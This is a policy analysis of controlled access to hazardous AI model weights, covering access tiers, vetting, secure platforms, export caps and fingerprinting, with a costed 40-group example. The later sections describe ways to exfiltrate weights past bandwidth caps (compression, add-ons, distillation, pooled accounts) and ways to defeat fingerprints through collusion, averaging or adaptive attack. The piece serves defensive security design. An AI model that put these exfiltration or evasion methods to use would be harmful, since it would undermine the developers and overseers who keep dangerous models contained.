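AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other biological molecules. Researchers outside industry have been able to request its weights since November 2024. On the request form, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, applicants give their name, country, institutional e-mail address and organisation, and a website confirming that the organisation exists. Google DeepMind aims to answer in two to three business days, about as fast as the quickest dbGaP committees, and can refuse anyone.

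Recipients may not use the weights commercially or share them outside their organisation. Boston University tells researchers who use its shared computers that each of them must request and download a separate copy. Every file contains an identifier linked to the request, and Google may keep records of who downloaded what for an extended period to investigate violations.

These terms protect commercial interests as well as the public. They forbid recipients to train similar structure-prediction models on AlphaFold 3's output, which would help a competitor but would not in itself endanger anyone. The case is therefore a better example of how to run a request system than of how to contain a dangerous model. Researchers also have less reason to pass copies around, because Google DeepMind runs a free prediction website for non-commercial users, though it covers a narrower range of molecules.

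Refusing an applicant does not stop them from using another group's model. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) notes that a skilled team with a model's code, its training data and enough computing power can build an equivalent. Restricting the weights therefore works only while the code, the data or the computing power is hard to get.

### Gated downloads on model hubs

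Hugging Face lets anyone who posts a model require users to request access before downloading the files. Users must share their username and e-mail address with the model's author, who can add further questions, according to Hugging Face's *Gated models*. The site grants access to individuals, not to whole organisations. By default it approves every request automatically, so authors who want to check applicants must switch to manual review, as Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* explains.

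Meta reviews requests for its later Llama models. Applicants fill in their details and accept a licence, and the review can take a few days, according to Meta's *Getting the models*. Refused applicants may not learn why. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, a user named hallowheart asked Meta to reconsider a request for its image model SAM 3 and asked whether more information would help. The user gave their affiliation as the Harbin Institute of Technology in China. One post cannot show how Meta treats applicants in general. Applicants to dbGaP can at least compare a refused request with the published consent limits.

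Gated downloads resemble registered access because neither requires anyone to review a research project. But registered access requires much better evidence of who the user is.

| | Gated download, default settings | Gated download, manual review | Registered access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user supplies | A username and e-mail address | The same, plus answers to the author's questions | Proof of identity and of status as a researcher or clinician |
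| Who checks it | Nobody | The model's author | An employer or a colleague who is already registered |
| What the user agrees to | To share contact details, and any licence terms | The same | Standard promises about security and proper use |
| What stops redistribution | The licence | The licence | The promises, and the threat of losing access to many databases |

With the default settings, a gated download gives the author a mailing list but hardly any control. Someone can open an account under a false name, download the file and post it elsewhere. Manual review can exclude some applicants, but approved applicants still receive an ordinary file, which they can share. Hugging Face says a common use of gating is to give early access to research models before a wider release. Weak controls matter less in that case because the author intends to publish the model anyway.

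### Vetting customers and keeping the weights

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. It is the same underlying model as the company's generally available Claude Fable 5.2, but without Fable's safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations apply through one verification programme for cybersecurity or another for the life sciences, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Business customers can also use the model through Anthropic's security product. Customers never receive the weights. Mythos costs the same as Fable, so they pay no visible extra charge for the vetting.

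The cybersecurity programme has three levels. In Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company explains that its generally available models block most cybersecurity work, since attackers could use the same help. Approved users face fewer blocks. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, gives more detail:

| Level | Who can apply | Typical work |
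|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individual researchers | Monitoring systems, responding to attacks, analysing malicious software |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Testing a system's defences by attacking it with permission |
| Specialized Access | Applicants who meet the strictest identity and security checks | Work that needs the fewest blocks |

Everyone in the programme must let Anthropic retain data on their use. By 15 December 2026, Defense Access users must also switch to a phishing-resistant login method and stop using API keys. An API key, a string of characters that lets a program use the model, works for anyone who has it. Removing the keys makes it harder for users to lend their access to others. Outsiders used lent access to reach UK Biobank's platform in two of the April 2026 exports.

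Hosted access is also easy to withdraw. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to withdraw public access to the earlier Mythos 5, citing national security, and the company complied. Two weeks later the government allowed more than 100 trusted American organisations to use it, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). Moon (2026), in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, also reported the partial return. No customer had a copy of the weights, so Anthropic did not have to ask anyone to certify that they had deleted one. However, a government can also use this control to cut off legitimate users just as quickly as dangerous ones.

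Verified security teams in the U.S. public sector have been able to use Mythos 5.2 through Amazon's cloud for government customers since 30 November, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). Under this arrangement, Anthropic has to trust Amazon as well as its own customers.

OpenAI has similar arrangements for biology. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted version of its services to selected institutions that already have contracts with it, after considering their biosafety and security controls. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the company began sponsoring vetted outside developers to build pandemic-preparedness tools with GPT-Rosalind, its restricted life-sciences model. OpenAI also opened the model to selected American and allied government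 partners.

Hosted access can support some research that seems to require the weights. Carter and Butchello note that some hosts let users retrain a model on their own data without seeing its weights. But interpretability research often requires direct access to the weights.

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) presents hosting a model as a step towards publishing its weights. The company, an American AI developer, suggests widening access gradually, through monitored access, retraining on its own servers and vetting defenders. Before publishing the weights of its Inkling models, it gave four outside organisations early access to test them. One tested whether the models would help with weapons and hacking, and another tested for deception and sabotage. The company also retrained the models to see how dangerous someone else could make them, and concluded that publication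 was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

### Outsiders who hold the weights

Programmes that give vetted outsiders the weights of a model because it is too dangerous to publish appear to be rarer than programmes that let them use a hosted copy. The nearest official rule comes from genomics. Under NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, researchers who train a generative AI model on controlled-access data may share the model only with collaborators who are also approved users. They may not keep the model or its weights after they close the project.

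This is controlled access to weights, although its purpose is to protect the people in the training data. Like every other NIH deletion rule, it is weak because the agency relies on the researcher's word. A researcher also has more reason to keep a trained model than a downloaded dataset, because she may have spent months building the model and can't request it again. NIH lets her renew the project to keep using the model, which reduces the temptation to keep it without permission but means the copy may exist for years.

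Carter and Butchello describe an unnamed American national laboratory that sorts its biodefence resources much as a statistical agency sorts its files. It has published some datasets and tools. It plans to share design systems that contain generative AI models with vetted universities and companies, though Carter and Butchello do not say whether these partners would receive the weights. Outsiders who want to use systems that also run experiments must come to the laboratory and work under direct supervision. At another national laboratory, staff run a restricted model of how epidemics would spread through the United States. Federal agencies ask about a scenario and receive a briefing on the results without handling the model.

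Technology might one day let developers share weights without losing control of them. OPAQUE, a security company, has proposed an open standard that locks weights to approved hardware. Systems of this kind usually encrypt the file and release the key only after verifying the computer's identity. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips. The demonstration showed how the checks would fit together but did not test whether they would withstand an attack on the hardware.

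### Proposals that borrow from data regimes

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative after studying six existing arrangements and interviewing 15 other experts. They sort biological AI tools into four risk levels and set looser conditions for using a hosted tool than for receiving a copy, because a host can monitor what users do.

| Risk level | Example | Who could receive the full model | Who could use it hosted |
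|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | A general model trained on many kinds of protein or DNA sequence, untested in a laboratory | Identified users with a relevant affiliation | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Identified users who also have a reason to use the tool | Identified users with a relevant affiliation |
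| 4 (high) | Trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and checked against new experiments | Identified users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identified users who also have a reason to use the tool |

At level 2, the developer might check only an institutional e-mail address, as databases of virus genomes already do. At level 4, the developer would read project plans, look for evidence of funding or institutional support, and might contact a colleague who knows the work. Carter and Butchello cite UK Biobank's access committee and the rules on human genome data as precedents, but they take most of their checks from companies that make DNA to order, which investigate customers who request pathogen sequences. They acknowledge that those companies go further with high-risk orders, often asking for a biosafety officer's signature.

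Level 2 may be too lenient for models that users can retrain. The developers of Evo 2, a general genome model, trained it without data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and it performed poorly on human viruses. When another team retrained it on human viruses, it became better at predicting their sequences and which coronavirus variants escape immunity, according to *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. Carter and Butchello advise developers to consider what users could do with the tool, but a general model that looks low-risk on release may become riskier if a recipient retrains it.

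For this reason, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* focuses on the data someone would need for retraining and proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels. Most biological data would fall into level 0 and stay unrestricted. Level 1 would cover the sequences and structures of viruses that infect complex organisms, while level 4 would cover data on variants that spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than natural strains. Controls would tighten from managed access at level 1 to advance screening of users at level 4, and the top two levels would require secure platforms organised around the Five Safes. The platforms would not let users export the weights of models trained on high-hazard data.

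The proposal borrows platforms from health research but rejects NIH's way of reviewing requests. It criticises data access committees for sometimes taking months, for decisions that scientists have found arbitrary, and for offering little chance of appeal. Instead, an independent Pathogen Data Board would write clear rules, with guaranteed deadlines and appeals to a neutral body. The rules would bind private companies as well as NIH's grantees.

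In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science*, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) argue for such controls. They cite a call to prevent harmful uses of biological AI, which more than 100 researchers endorsed after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering.

Other plans draw on different traditions. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, plans tiered access to its vaccine-design data and tools. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) instead propose adapting the customer checks that banks use to prevent money laundering. They argue that filters on a model's output are unreliable in biology because nobody can yet predict well what a new sequence will do.

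### Objections from open-science researchers

One objection is that restrictions would hurt scientists' careers and budgets. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, points out that promotion committees reward researchers for releasing weights, while their laboratories pay to host a model. Restrictions can also make publishing harder. The group with the epidemic model told Carter and Butchello that few journals would accept its results without open access to the model.

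Carter and Butchello reply that funders should pay for hosting, and that platforms could give peer reviewers the full model when they need it. One participant in their project suggested that journals run such platforms. These measures would cover hosting costs and allow peer review, but young researchers would still compete for jobs against colleagues whose models anyone can download and cite.

Another objection is that tests of legitimacy favour rich, established institutions over others, especially newer ones and those in poorer countries. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees also warned that some scientists may not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests could bring funding cuts or intimidation. One suggestion from the interviews was to have a person, rather than an automated check, assess the information that applicants provide. Carter and Butchello argue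 that a hosted tool reaches more scientists than a file that needs expertise and powerful computers. Their argument is persuasive for scientists who only want to use a model, but less so for those who want to study its internal workings.

Critics can also say that restrictions come too late, since much pathogen data is already online and anyone can use it to retrain an open model. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, a co-author of both papers on pathogen data, accepts that legitimate researchers should have access, but told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that the data should not go online "where no one can track who downloads it". The proposed levels apply only to new data, so their value depends on how much more dangerous that data will be than what has already been released.

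American law may limit any compulsory scheme for restricting weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that a licensing system should include free-speech protections even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. US courts generally expect licensing decisions about speech to be quick and open to prompt review by a judge. The deadlines and appeals proposed for pathogen data would therefore help a weights regime withstand legal challenges, as well as helping researchers.

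## Testing each feature on model weights, with a worked example

Suppose a developer has a language model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. The developer thinks the model is too dangerous to publish, but outside researchers have good reasons to study it. At two bytes per parameter, the weights fill 140 gigabytes (GB). The table gives an assessment of how well each feature of the data regimes would work for this file.

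| Feature | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Carries over, altered | The developer sorts models by what they can do, and can't tighten a tier after sending out copies |
| Purpose review | Carries over, altered | Reviewers have no participants' consent to check a project against |
| Institutional signatory | Carries over | A university has the same power over its staff whatever file they handle |
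| Criminal liability | Fails without a new law | A contract can't create a crime |
| Secure platform | Carries over and works better | The file is too large to leave quickly |
| Output checking | Carries over, altered | Checkers must look for dangerous content as well as stolen weights |
| Deletion certificates | Fail | One forgotten copy is enough to cause harm |
| Tracing | Carries over, altered | Marks in the weights survive ordinary changes better than deliberate evasion |
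| Bans | Carry over only on a platform | A banned user who has a copy can go on using it |

### Deciding who gets access

Carter and Butchello give three reasons to put a biological tool in a higher tier: its developer used new experimental data, it can produce designs very unlike anything in nature, or it works across many kinds of organism. They add that a full assessment needs people who understand how weapons programmes work, and that many developers have no access to such people.

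NIH moved its summary results into a stricter tier in 2008, which was only partly effective. A developer can't tighten a tier after sending out copies of a model's weights, so it is safer to start a new model in a strict tier and loosen the conditions later.

A small public model could serve roughly the same purpose as synthetic files. Researchers could write and debug experiments on it, then use the restricted model for the final run. EvolutionaryScale, for example, offers its protein model ESM3 as a hosted service and publishes a smaller version for academic research. But experiments on the small model can't reveal an ability that only the large one has.

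In purpose review, the committee would have to ask whether the project could endanger the public and whether an open model would serve just as well. Carter and Butchello suggest checking the applicant by, for example, a video call, a government identity document or a publication record. They would accept a reasonable explanation from an applicant who has no publication record. As at dbGaP, such checks reveal little about intentions. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of whether models refuse hazardous biology requests, notes that nobody has yet systematically deployed checks of institutional affiliation for AI biosecurity.

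If the research happens on a platform, a committee has an advantage over dbGaP's because staff can compare the code a group runs with the approved project from the first day, without waiting for a paper.

The requirement that a university sign for its researchers could apply to model weights almost unchanged. In the three-tier scheme that Feldman and colleagues propose, research institutions vouch for their own researchers at the first tier. A university can train, supervise and dismiss its staff whether they work on genomes or weights. It could not pay for the damage if a misused model helped to start an epidemic, so the signature is useful mainly for making someone answerable for the users. Independent safety researchers would need a sponsor to sign for them.

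Criminal liability is harder to copy. The Census Bureau can threaten researchers with prison because a statute makes it a crime to disclose census answers. Laws against stealing trade secrets or breaking into computers may cover some thefts of weights. But those laws protect the developer's property and systems, so an approved user who obtained dangerous instructions from the model might not break them. A legislature could make it a crime to pass on restricted weights, though that would do little to deter people beyond the reach of its courts.

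### A file too large to leave quickly

Suppose the platform's hardware allows only 1 GB a day to leave. Exporting a full copy of the weights would then take 140 days. A health table with 500,000 rows and 20 short columns has ten million values, which take up 50 megabytes (MB) at about five characters each. That is a twentieth of the daily allowance, so a user could export the table in minutes. To make exporting the table take 140 days, the holder would have to limit all its users together to about 0.36 MB a day, which is too little for many ordinary charts.

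Photographing the screen is also much less useful for stealing weights than for stealing patient data. One photograph can capture a patient's whole record, but capturing the weights would take 28 million photographs at 5,000 characters per screen.

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a forum post, proposed limiting uploads so that an attacker who completely controlled the servers would still have to get the large weights file through a connection with limited bandwidth. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes an early version of such limits at the company, along with a rule that two people must authorise access to weights. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if nobody detects the theft. The standard assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs users need, and requires other controls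 where they are not.

A cap only delays theft, so staff have to notice it in time. At 1 GB a day, a thief could take 365 GB in a year, enough for two and a half copies of the weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that every outgoing message match an incoming request. A compromised server could then send data only in reply to a request.

### Four ways around the cap

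The table shows how much faster a thief could work by taking something smaller than the full file.

| What leaves | Size | Time at 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights, 16 bits per parameter | 140 GB | 140 days |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 35 GB | 35 days |
| Weights compressed to 2 bits | 17.5 GB | 17.5 days |
| A small fine-tuned add-on | 0.17 GB | About 4 hours |

Compression makes a model somewhat worse, but a thief may accept a loss of quality that a paying customer would not. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) studies this danger and considers limiting uploads and making weights harder to compress. The holder should therefore base the cap on the smallest copy that would still be dangerous.

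Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. Researchers often do this by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of extra numbers, the add-on. For a matrix with *d*₁ inputs and *d*₂ outputs, an add-on of rank *r* needs *r* × (*d*₁ + *d*₂) numbers. If a model has 80 layers and a researcher adapts four 8,192 by 8,192 matrices in each at rank 16, the add-on has about 84 million numbers and takes up 168 MB.

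An add-on is of little use without the model it belongs to. But if the developer made the restricted model by fine-tuning one that anyone can download, a thief needs only the difference between the two, which may fit in an add-on of this size. A cap therefore gives such a model little protection.

A third route is distillation, in which someone trains another model to imitate the restricted one's answers. At four characters per token (a word or part of a word), 1 GB of text holds about 250 million tokens. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that a model's refusals might prevent a distilled copy from learning its dangerous abilities. Refusals can't provide that protection on a research platform where people study the model with its refusals removed, so the platform needs a separate limit on how much text each user can collect.

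Several accounts could also act together. If 40 groups could each export 1 GB a day, they could remove the full weights in three and a half days, so the cap has to apply to the whole platform.

The platform could set a lower cap by compressing legitimate traffic. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that ordinary language compresses much better than weights. It suggests that the most capable models could send only a few bits to answer questions from a weaker model, which would then write the full reply.

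### Research that needs the weights

Interpretability researchers need to read and change a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, but they can do this without holding the weights. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a researcher writes an experiment specifying which internal values to read or alter, and a shared service runs it on a large model and returns the results. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European service of the same kind.

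NDIF hosts open-weight models, so its operators don't have to worry about users taking the weights. For a restricted model, the researcher would also have to analyse the activations on the platform. If each of the 80 layers produces 8,192 two-byte numbers per token, one token yields 1.3 MB of activations. Exporting all the activations for fewer than 800 tokens would use up the one gigabyte that the whole platform may export each day. A researcher could export charts and statistics, but not a large collection of activations to study elsewhere.

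Fine-tuning research needs more openness than commercial hosts offer when they retrain a model for a customer. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that one such run on an OpenAI model cost only $17.42 and another $37.95. But OpenAI did not disclose the training method, so the researchers could conclude little about how fine-tuning itself affected safety. A research platform would have to publish its method and let users choose the settings.

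Commercial hosts also screen training examples and reject harmful sets, according to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025). Someone testing whether an attacker could remove a model's safeguards may need to train it on harmful examples. The platform would have to turn off the filter for approved projects and prevent the altered model from leaving the platform.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that an interface can offer much of this access without handing over the parameters. It distinguishes black-box access, in which a tester sees only the model's answers, from grey-box access to some internal values and white-box access, which covers all of them and allows fine-tuning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most outside evaluations are still black-box.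 Charnock and colleagues also note that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They also warn that a dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack, and that the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers can reveal details of its design. Secure enclaves, which keep each side's secrets from the other, still require all parties to be online at the same time.

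A platform can therefore serve most of this research, though less conveniently. It can't reproduce years of attempts by thousands of strangers to alter a published model, so testing safeguards on a platform would only suggest how long they might last in public.

### Checking what leaves

Output checkers on health platforms have little experience with models. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) notes that a standard handbook for checkers covers tables, graphs and regressions but leaves out machine-learning models. It also cites Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues, who interviewed twenty secure platforms and found no guidelines, mature processes or tools for assessing models.

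The simplest rule for a weights platform is to let no model, add-on or raw activations leave, much like Genomics England's ban on exporting trained models. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) argues that such bans prevent other scientists from reproducing results. The platform could reduce this problem by saving each group's code so that another approved group can rerun it, though critics without access would still have to trust the results.

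An exported file can also contain dangerous information even if it doesn't help anyone steal the weights. A page of laboratory instructions takes up about 3 kilobytes, so no practical cap on file size would stop it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* suggests limiting exports from its proposed platforms to aggregate figures, statistics and vetted summaries that nobody could act on. This rule also suits model weights, but it requires checkers who can recognise dangerous biology or a working cyberattack.

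### Deletion and tracing

If the developer sent out copies instead, it would have to rely on deletion certificates, which can't give the assurance it needs. If all 40 groups signed one in good faith, but each had an independent 10% chance of having forgotten a copy, the chance that at least one copy remained would be 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or 98.5%.

For model weights, the counterpart of UK Biobank's project codes is a fingerprint in each recipient's copy. An identifier in the file, like AlphaFold 3's, helps only someone who can examine the file. If a thief runs the model as a hosted service, the developer can only query it, so researchers have tried to hide fingerprints in a model's answers.

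*From Bits to Beliefs* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) encodes a 64-bit identity in a model's choices on 192 ordinary questions, each with two acceptable answers. The method edits the model so that its choices form a highly redundant code. Each group of eight answers makes one symbol, and the identity can be recovered if up to eight of the 24 symbols are wrong. If errors are random, the method tolerates about one answer in twenty not matching the code.

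In tests on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the method recovered the identity every time after fine-tuning, merging with other models, removing a fifth of the weights and compressing to 4 bits. Average scores on standard tests fell by at most 0.02. Older methods did much worse, and one lost its fingerprint completely in one model after every kind of fine-tuning tested. *EverTracer* (2025) reports that one earlier scheme fell to almost 0% after fine-tuning. Marks read directly from the weights are also usually weak after distillation or merging, according to *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026).

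Hong and colleagues tested proof of ownership, which needs only one mark. To trace a leak to one of 40 groups, the developer needs a different mark in each copy. In *Prompt2Fingerprint*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a generator that produces a new mark from a written description, such as a user's identity, without further training for each copy. It succeeded in 96% to 100% of cases on models with up to 7 billion parameters, and most marks survived fine-tuning. In *EmbTracker*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) also put a distinct mark in each participant's copy and reported verification rates near 100%.

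Recipients can try to defeat the marks by comparing copies, since any question the copies answer differently may be part of a fingerprint. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, assign each secret question at random to about 24% of the copies. With 2,048 questions, each copy holds about 500, and any three copies share about 29. Comparing those three copies does not reveal the shared questions, because all three answer them alike. In tests against three colluders, the method almost always identified at least one. The number of questions needed to guarantee this rises, in their formula, with 2^*K* × *K*^(*K*+1) for *K* colluders, so going from three to five colluders multiplies it by about 770.

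The developer also has to avoid accusing the wrong group. In this method, the chance that an unrelated model gives any one secret answer is at most 1/*k*. If a copy holds *M* questions and the developer requires *m* matches, the chance of a false match is at most

exp[ −(2/*M*) × (*m* − *M*/*k*)² ].

With *M* = 500, *m* = 250 and *k* = 3, this probability is less than one in a trillion. Fine-tuning would probably leave enough matches, since more than 60% of the marks survived fine-tuning even when the team inserted 8,192.

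Colluders could also average the weights of their copies. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that averaging copies of an image generator can produce a model whose mark does not reliably match anyone's. The paper's method makes the averaged model work badly instead of trying to trace it.

These results mostly concern ordinary changes, which UK Biobank's codes also survive. Marks hold up much worse against determined thieves. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods against a host who knows how the fingerprinting works and tries to avoid detection. They evaded eight of them completely, another 94% of the time and the last 65% of the time, with little loss in the model's usefulness. One of the eight was the method for tracing colluders, on which Nasery had also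 worked. Hong and colleagues' newer method was not among the ten, and they tested it mostly against ordinary changes.

Fingerprints could therefore help trace a careless or hasty leak. In 2024 an anonymous user posted miqu-1-70b, an internal model that a company had shared privately with early-access users. A mark unique to each recipient might have shown whose copy it was. A skilled thief could probably hide the mark, just as a seller of UK Biobank data could delete the column of codes. Even if the trace succeeded, copies of the model would keep circulating, as LLaMA's did after it leaked.

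Bans have the same limit, since a banned user can keep using a downloaded copy. Toh and Jain point out that someone with a copy can combine it with other models or build it into an autonomous agent. If the model were available only on a platform, a ban would end the user's access to both the model and their altered versions of it.

### A regime for 40 research groups

The example below applies these verdicts to the 70-billion-parameter model. A public body or the developer runs the platform, and an independent committee decides who gets access so that the developer can't exclude its critics. All figures are illustrative assumptions, including 1,500 working hours per employee per year.

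| Step | Rule | Assumption | Staff hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Two reviewers, a decision within 20 working days, one appeal | 60 applications at 10 hours each | 600 |
| Agreement, close-out and user support | The university signs, and every user signs personally | 4 users per group, one full-time employee | 1,500 |
| Platform | The weights stay on the operator's servers | Three full-time engineers | 4,500 |
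| Monitoring (most likely to fail) | Staff follow up alerts and look at a sample of sessions | Three full-time employees | 4,500 |
| Export checks | A specialist reads every file | 2 requests per group each month, 1.5 hours each | 1,440 |

Applicants must explain why an open model would not be enough, and a colleague at the university confirms the project. The agreement requires them to report any incident within 24 hours and to accept logging of everything they do on the platform. Each user logs in with a physical security key, which makes accounts harder to lend.

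One of the platform's two export limits is a hardware cap of 1 GB a day on all outgoing traffic, including what appears on users' screens. Remote-desktop software that sends 50 MB an hour would use this up in 20 user-hours, so the platform sends mostly text, at about 6 MB a day for each of the 160 users. Someone could still export a copy of the weights, compressed to 2 bits each, in 17.5 days, so the staff have to detect a break-in within about two weeks.

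The second limit is 40 MB of exported files per group per year, which is enough for papers, charts and code. If all 40 groups colluded, they could export 1.6 GB in a year, about 1% of the full weights or 9% of a 2-bit copy.

When a project ends, the operator closes the accounts and deletes the group's altered models, add-ons and saved activations. It keeps the code and logs for five years so that others can check the results. The researchers keep their approved exports, and they don't need to certify that they deleted the weights because they have no copy.

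The staff hours add up to 12,540 a year, or the work of 8.4 full-time employees. At $200,000 each, including overheads, they cost about $1.67 million. If each group uses a server with eight AI chips for 1,000 hours a year, at $2.50 per chip-hour, computing costs another $800,000. With $300,000 for outside security tests, the total is about $2.8 million, or $69,000 per group. That is more than nine times the cost estimated earlier for the UK Biobank project.

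Much of the cost is fixed, so with only ten groups it would be almost $200,000 per group. Özcan and colleagues warn that access schemes need continuing investment and monitoring. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative writes that the organisation plans to develop a platform with partners to demonstrate managed access to biological models. That work could provide some real cost figures.

Monitoring is the step most likely to fail. Export limits can't stop users from remembering what they read, and alerts won't easily distinguish a dishonest user, or an outsider with a borrowed account, from researchers who request dangerous answers to test safeguards.

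The operator can reduce the risk by showing researchers less of the model's output. For most tests of safeguards, software on the platform could grade the model's answers and return only the scores. A researcher who needed to read the answers would do so with a second approved person from a different institution present. Planted tests would show how often staff notice misuse, as they would for access committees. But some researchers would still have to read dangerous text to check that the grading software works, and for them the regime would depend on the committee having chosen the right people.
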